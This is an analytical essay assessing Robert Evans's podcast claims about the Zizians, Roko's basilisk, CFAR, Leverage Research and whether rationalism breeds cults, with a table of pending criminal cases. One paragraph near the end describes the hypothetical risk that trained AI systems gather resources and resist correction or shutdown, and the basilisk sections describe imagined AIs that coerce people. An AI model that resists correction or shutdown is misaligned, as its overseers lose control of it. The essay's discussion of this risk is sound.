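The best evidence for Evans's description comes from LaSota's blog. *The Zizians* quotes her as writing that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks". Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes another passage, where she says she came to believe that if she persisted in trying to save the world, a coalition of all the unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. She thought they would do this to demoralise her and so improve their own chances of existing. She added that even if the deliberate part of her mind had good decision theory, the instinctive part did not.

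LaSota's fear differs slightly from the basilisk that Roko described. Roko's AI is friendly and punishes people for doing too little to help, whereas LaSota feared unfriendly AIs that punish people for helping at all. Wikipedia blurs this difference by saying that she believes the basilisk is real. Evans seems to have preserved it, because the summary of part two says she feared that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she went on trying to save the world.

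The difference matters because the two threats cancel out, much as rival gods do in the objection to Pascal's wager. LaSota did not instinctively draw that conclusion. Her case also lends some support to Yudkowsky's worry about variants, because the one she found made her miserable even though it was no more logical than Roko's.

Evans compared her to people who grow up in harsh evangelical communities and fear that God will send them to hell for a minor sin. According to the summary, he was struck that she could not win whatever she did. The comparison is convincing as an account of how she felt, but it fits LessWrong less well. Evangelical children usually hear about hell from parents and pastors who believe in it and want them to believe in it too. Nobody in authority at LessWrong was teaching the basilisk, and most of the site's readers thought the argument was wrong. The closest similarity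 is that Yudkowsky reacted as though the thought itself were dangerous, which is unlikely to have reassured an anxious admirer.

Apollo Mojave, the pseudonymous author of *The Zizians*, thinks that LaSota got over her fear by trying to become a basilisk herself. Mojave says that LaSota privately favoured "Nuremberg Trials" after the arrival of superintelligence, to punish people for eating meat. The pamphlet for the 2019 protest at the CFAR reunion says that "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave takes "hell" to include a future that suits humans while other animals go on suffering. Mojave was writing to warn people away from the group, and the claim about trials concerns unpublished views, so it deserves some caution. The pamphlet is better evidence. Its threat resembles Roko's more closely than LaSota's own nightmare did, because a good power punishes people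 who failed to build the right future.

### What Evans may have left out

The summary omits four facts that would change how a listener understood the story: the imagined AI was benevolent, Roko was objecting to it, most commenters rejected his argument, and the ban ended by 2015. Evans may have mentioned all four, since the software reduced his three minutes on the basilisk in part one to a few sentences. Listeners to part two did at least hear a reason to reject the argument, though not the one Yudkowsky gave Roko in 2010.

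The AI's benevolence is the fact Evans is most likely to have missed, because it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea comes from Ellison's furious computer. Other critics have included it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes a "tech deity" programmed to want to benefit humans as much as possible. But the article misdates Roko's post to 2011, and it treats the basilisk as the largest or most influential belief community built on fear of an AI god, although the 2016 survey found very few believers.

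Leaving out Roko's purpose would weaken Evans's argument about the community more. A member who warns against building a proposed AI because it might torture its supporters is criticising Yudkowsky's plan. Without that context, the post looks like a statement of the community's beliefs. In 2022 a LessWrong user answering *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* blamed RationalWiki for this confusion. According to the user's sarcastic account, RationalWiki's editors decided that a post on LessWrong must represent what everyone there believed, and that its deletion made it Yudkowsky's darkest secret. Journalists then found RationalWiki's article near the top of Google's results and repeated the story.

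The user is hardly neutral, and RationalWiki's editors were also answering emails from frightened people. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger put much of the blame on LessWrong itself, arguing that the ban had left members little chance to explain their views, so outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and half-understood logs. But his correction had been online for almost ten years by the time Evans made his series.

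## Does rationalism breed cults and apocalyptic belief, as Evans says?

Evans distinguishes cults from cult dynamics, his term for practices such as private language and rapid bonding that cults exploit but that fandoms and other harmless groups also have. According to the effective altruist who praised the series on the movement's forum, Evans stressed that rationalism is not itself a cult. He argues, without relying on the basilisk, that its private vocabulary, mission to save the world and intense workshops prepare people for one, so somebody like Ziz LaSota has much less to do to become a cult leader.

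This claim is more careful than his episode titles suggest, and the forum reviewer shares part of Evans's worry. The reviewer has long opposed "circling" at effective altruist events. In this exercise, people tell each other what they are feeling in the moment. It can quickly make strangers feel close, and it can bring up problems that are better discussed with a therapist.

### The CFAR event and Synanon

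Evans's main evidence is LaSota's account of an event run by CFAR. Evans reportedly said the event was almost the same as a meeting of Synanon, which began in California in 1958 as a drug rehabilitation programme. Synanon's members played "the Game", sitting in a circle for hours and shouting accusations, true or invented, at one person after another. By the late 1970s its founder, Charles Dederich, was pressing men to have vasectomies and couples to swap partners. In 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against the organisation.

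CFAR ran a gentle kind of circle, the Hamming circle, and a harsh kind, the doom circle. In a Hamming circle, people in a small group take turns describing the biggest problem in their lives, and the others ask questions and try to help. It is named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician who liked to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a doom circle, everyone else tells each person what is most likely to ruin them, and that person usually answers only with thanks.

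Evans reportedly exempted Hamming circles from the comparison with Synanon's Game, and he was right to. A doom circle does resemble the Game, since in both a group criticises one member at a time, face to face. But people at a workshop go home when it ends, whereas Synanon's members lived there, played the Game every week, and stood to lose their homes and friends if they left.

LaSota had moved to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI safety, and a senior figure at CFAR told her she was probably "net negative" for the cause, according to Read. That would be crushing to hear from people she had hoped to join in saving the world. It also gave her a reason to describe CFAR in the worst light, which matters because Evans's comparison relies on her word. By the time she and her friends barricaded CFAR's reunion, she believed that MIRI's leaders had covered up serious crimes.

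Asterisk gives a milder picture of CFAR. The organisation mostly tests new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and drops a technique if it doesn't seem to leave people better off. In the past it sometimes blurred the line between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy. This doesn't directly contradict LaSota, because an hour with a volunteer is very different from a residential event for people who want to work on AI.

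Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, would have been a less compromised witness for Evans. In 2021 she wrote that people with power at MIRI and CFAR would "debug" their subordinates' minds, that some people there had psychotic breaks, and that she and others had drifted away from family and old friends. Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, replied that the trouble came mainly from a cult-like circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. Taylor disputed this. Alexander was defending the two institutions, but he blamed a circle led by someone who used to run one of them, so his reply does little to defend the community as a whole.

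Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. An organisation trying to build a cult would be unlikely to turn away such a committed recruit. Salamon has since compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. The journalist Ian Leslie, who calls Salamon "a sensible rationalist", adds that the Zizians came to despise the movement's mainstream.

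### What Asterisk found

Five months after Evans's series, Asterisk published the most useful test of his claim, an article by Ozy Brennan. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with troubled groups on the edges of the movement, and others who remembered its early days. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These connections got people to talk frankly, but may also have made Brennan kinder to the community than a stranger would have been.

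Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no serious harm. The worst after the Zizians were Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, and Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Black Lotus's dominant leader, Brent Dill, taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves. One former member thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs.

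No single person was responsible for what went wrong at Leverage. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's minds, and later suspected that harmful mental processes could pass from person to person. They called these "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around someone's beliefs about magic, and the organisation split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

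Brennan blames some of this on Yudkowsky's early essays, the Sequences, which seem to promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can solve their problems and join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Several interviewees said the essays supply the raw material for a cult. Readers arrive wanting a trustworthy authority to perfect their minds and give them a part in the grand plan, but they find ordinary people working things out as they go.

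Brennan's article is fairly favorable to Yudkowsky himself. Brennan says that he has kept his distance from efforts to build the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and shows little interest in running a cult. When Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the Zizians' former landlord, dictated a statement addressed to Yudkowsky from jail, Yudkowsky refused to read it because he thought people should not gain an audience by committing crimes. His refusal fits Brennan's description better than Evans's comparison of him to L. Ron Hubbard. But it doesn't clear him of responsibility for the promises, which can attract people who want a guru whether or not he wants to be one.

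Brennan finds the wider community "remarkably functional". Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He would get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. The mission and jargon that worry Evans seem to have done Blume good.

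Intense psychological sessions look more dangerous. People in the troubled groups described tense ten-hour conversations about what somebody had meant by eating the last chip, while those in the healthy groups learned to drive or scrambled thirty eggs in a wok. At Leverage, likewise, the people launching a cryptocurrency did better than those who spent their days examining each other's minds. Evans is therefore right to be suspicious of group psychology, but workshops are the wrong place to look for it, because they last a few days and bring in strangers. The damage at Leverage built up among people who worked, lived and slept with one another, and who had nobody outside to ask whether any of it was normal.

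### What the courts have decided

Brennan's boldest claim is that the Zizians' beliefs were the main cause of their violence. In Brennan's account, they attacked their landlord and got into a shootout with officers because they believed, based on their version of decision theory, that they should always escalate when threatened. Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in isolation, threats or lack of sleep. Evans gave his listeners much the same explanation as Brennan.

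Both accounts go further than the courts, which do not appear to have convicted anyone over the six deaths. Two of the dead were Zizians. The landlord, Curtis Lind, shot and killed Emma Borhanian in 2022 during what he said was an attack on him, and Ophelia Bauckholt died in the Vermont shootout. The other four were Lind, who was stabbed to death in January 2025; the Border Patrol agent David Maland; and Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member of the group.

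| Defendant | Main charges | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; supplying the gun that killed Maland | Denies killing her parents; murder charges date from June 2026 |
| Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Lind in 2022; murder of Borhanian | Trial due in January 2027 |
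| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in 2025 | Charged |
| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive; state charges of trespassing and of gun and drug possession | Will represent herself in the federal case |
| Daniel Blank | The same state charges as LaSota | Charged |

Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reports that Leatham and Dao are charged with murdering their own friend. They can be charged because California law can hold attackers responsible for a death their crime causes, even if the victim of the attack fired the shot.

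In the newest murder case, against Zajko, the prosecutor says she did not act alone (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. In the federal case, a judge had agreed by June to have LaSota's mental competency evaluated, and in November Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that she would represent herself.

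Youngblut's case matters most for the decision theory explanation. In a filing that Keays (2026) covered in *‘Substantial concerns’*, her lawyer wrote that there was reason to doubt the accuracy and candour of the officers' accounts of the shootout. A belief in always escalating might help to explain why she fired first at a traffic stop, if she did, but there may be less for the theory to explain if the officers' accounts are wrong. A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that the judge wanted closer supervision of how the two sides share evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

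### Cause or attraction?

Rationalism might attract people who were already at risk, so even if prosecutors prove every charge, that won't show that it made the defendants dangerous. Suppose two communities have 5,000 members each, and 100 people in the first and 1,000 in the second are ill, lonely or broke. If 3% of such people end up in an abusive group wherever they go, the first community will have three cases and the second will have thirty, even though neither community's ideas have hurt anyone.

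Rationalism does attract such people. Most members of the troubled groups that Asterisk describes were in precarious positions. Many had mental illnesses or a history of abuse, or could barely pay Bay Area rents, and a disproportionate number were transgender people, whose families often cut them off. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anybody else, and that people find a murder more interesting when it involves an unusual philosophy.

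To settle the question, a researcher would have to follow equally vulnerable people who joined the rationalists or other demanding circles, such as start-ups or the Bay Area's many self-improvement groups, and compare how they fared. Nobody seems to have done this. Brennan sought out people from groups that had gone wrong, so those interviews can show how a group went wrong but not how often this happens.

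Some evidence still suggests that the ideas matter. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, it will be hard to blame sleep deprivation or the presence of a domineering leader. Leverage's researchers tried to live by a simplified model of the mind that they had invented, and some may have left partners over a passing irritation that, according to the model, was their true feeling. In both cases, people may have acted on a theory that most of us would have ignored.

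Rationalists call this habit "taking ideas seriously" and consider it a virtue. Read thinks it makes them easy recruits. He quotes LessWrong's description of a person who would enjoy the site as someone who wants to improve, changes their mind when they hear a good argument, and isn't afraid of weird conclusions. He argues that such a person can be persuaded of anything, because they can't dismiss an argument with "that sounds nuts".

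This is too sweeping, because the same description fits many good scientists, and most of LessWrong's readers rejected Roko's basilisk. But Brennan, who likes the community far more than Read does, similarly advises people to trust a long, abstract chain of reasoning less, especially if it ends in permission to hurt somebody. Taylor adds that rationalists who stop trusting ordinary experts don't always start thinking for themselves. Some find a new authority instead, and have then given up society's usual ways of catching mistakes without replacing them.

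It is also hard to separate causing people's problems from attracting people who already have them. Even if rationalist ideas never made a stable person dangerous, rationalism bears some responsibility for what happens if the Sequences draw in desperate people by promising to fix their lives and the community then can't help them. Brennan recommends more realistic expectations for newcomers and more support for those who are struggling. Evans's phrase "fertile ground" fits this version of the charge well, but he has not shown that the rationalist community is more fertile ground than the rest of the Bay Area.

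### Does the fear of AI come from films?

Apocalyptic belief does exist among rationalists. Many expect AI as capable as people to arrive very soon, and many of those think it will probably kill everyone unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent it. Expecting the end of the world is not unusual in America. A survey of 1,409 Americans, which UC Irvine publicised, found that about a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. But choosing a career because of this belief, as some rationalists have, takes more commitment than agreeing with a pollster. According to Brennan, the belief can make any other work seem pointless, which is hard on people who lack the skills to work on AI.

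Evans and his guests reportedly traced the fear of AI to *The Terminator* and Harlan Ellison, but the published argument doesn't depend on either. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a system has learned. More resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. A system much better at planning than people might therefore gather resources and resist correction, whatever its ultimate goal, and its intelligence wouldn't by itself make it care about people. Critics can reasonably doubt that trained systems will have stable goals of this sort, or that they will outgrow human control before anyone can fix them. Those are doubts about engineering, and evidence that fiction influenced Yudkowsky wouldn't settle them.

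Many people with no roots in the rationalist community share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main developers of the methods behind modern AI, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their views were not wholly independent of Yudkowsky, who had been campaigning for two decades, but they knew the technology far better than most of his readers did.

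Zack Davis, a longtime member and frequent critic of the community, made a more general objection in August 2025, writing to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was working on a book about the rationalists and had compared their beliefs to a religion. Davis argued that if religious appeal explained the movement, the futurist Ray Kurzweil should have founded it, since his promises of immortality sound much more like salvation than anything in the Sequences. Davis thought Yudkowsky had won over engineers because they found his reasoning credible. He wrote that rationalists put AI in the same category as asteroid strikes and global warming, and that it is a mistake to judge a belief by the literary genre it resembles.

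Davis is right that an argument can appeal to engineers because it is written in their language, even if it isn't true, but his comparison with Kurzweil is weaker. Vassar told Metz that October that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster than Kurzweil's without a similar record of successful predictions. He suspected that apocalyptic warnings are more popular than accurate forecasts.

Vassar also gave some unexpected support to Evans's claim about fiction. He said that the intuitive case against building such machines had been obvious since the first stories about Frankenstein and robots, and that he and his friends had wanted to find out whether it could be made rigorous. Alan Turing had made the same connection in a lecture in about 1951, when he said he expected machines to take control eventually and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Fiction probably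 did help people imagine the danger, but that is no reason to think the danger isn't real.

Rationalists also disagree about how and when dangerous AI might arrive. Davis listed several who doubted in 2025 that the chatbots of the day would lead directly to it. Taylor had argued as early as 2019 that people in the field had incentives to exaggerate how soon powerful AI would come, a kind of public criticism that is unusual among members of a doomsday cult.

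The sharpest disagreement is between Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and the accelerationists Evans attacked in 2024, who want to speed it up. The summaries of the 2025 series don't mention this contrast, but they are too brief to show that Evans left it out. A listener who missed it could easily think the two camps belong to the same movement.

The charge that AI safety is a cult came up again in September 2026 on *Better Offline*, Ed Zitron's podcast on Evans's network, Cool Zone Media. Evans does not host the show, so what is said on it is not evidence of his views.
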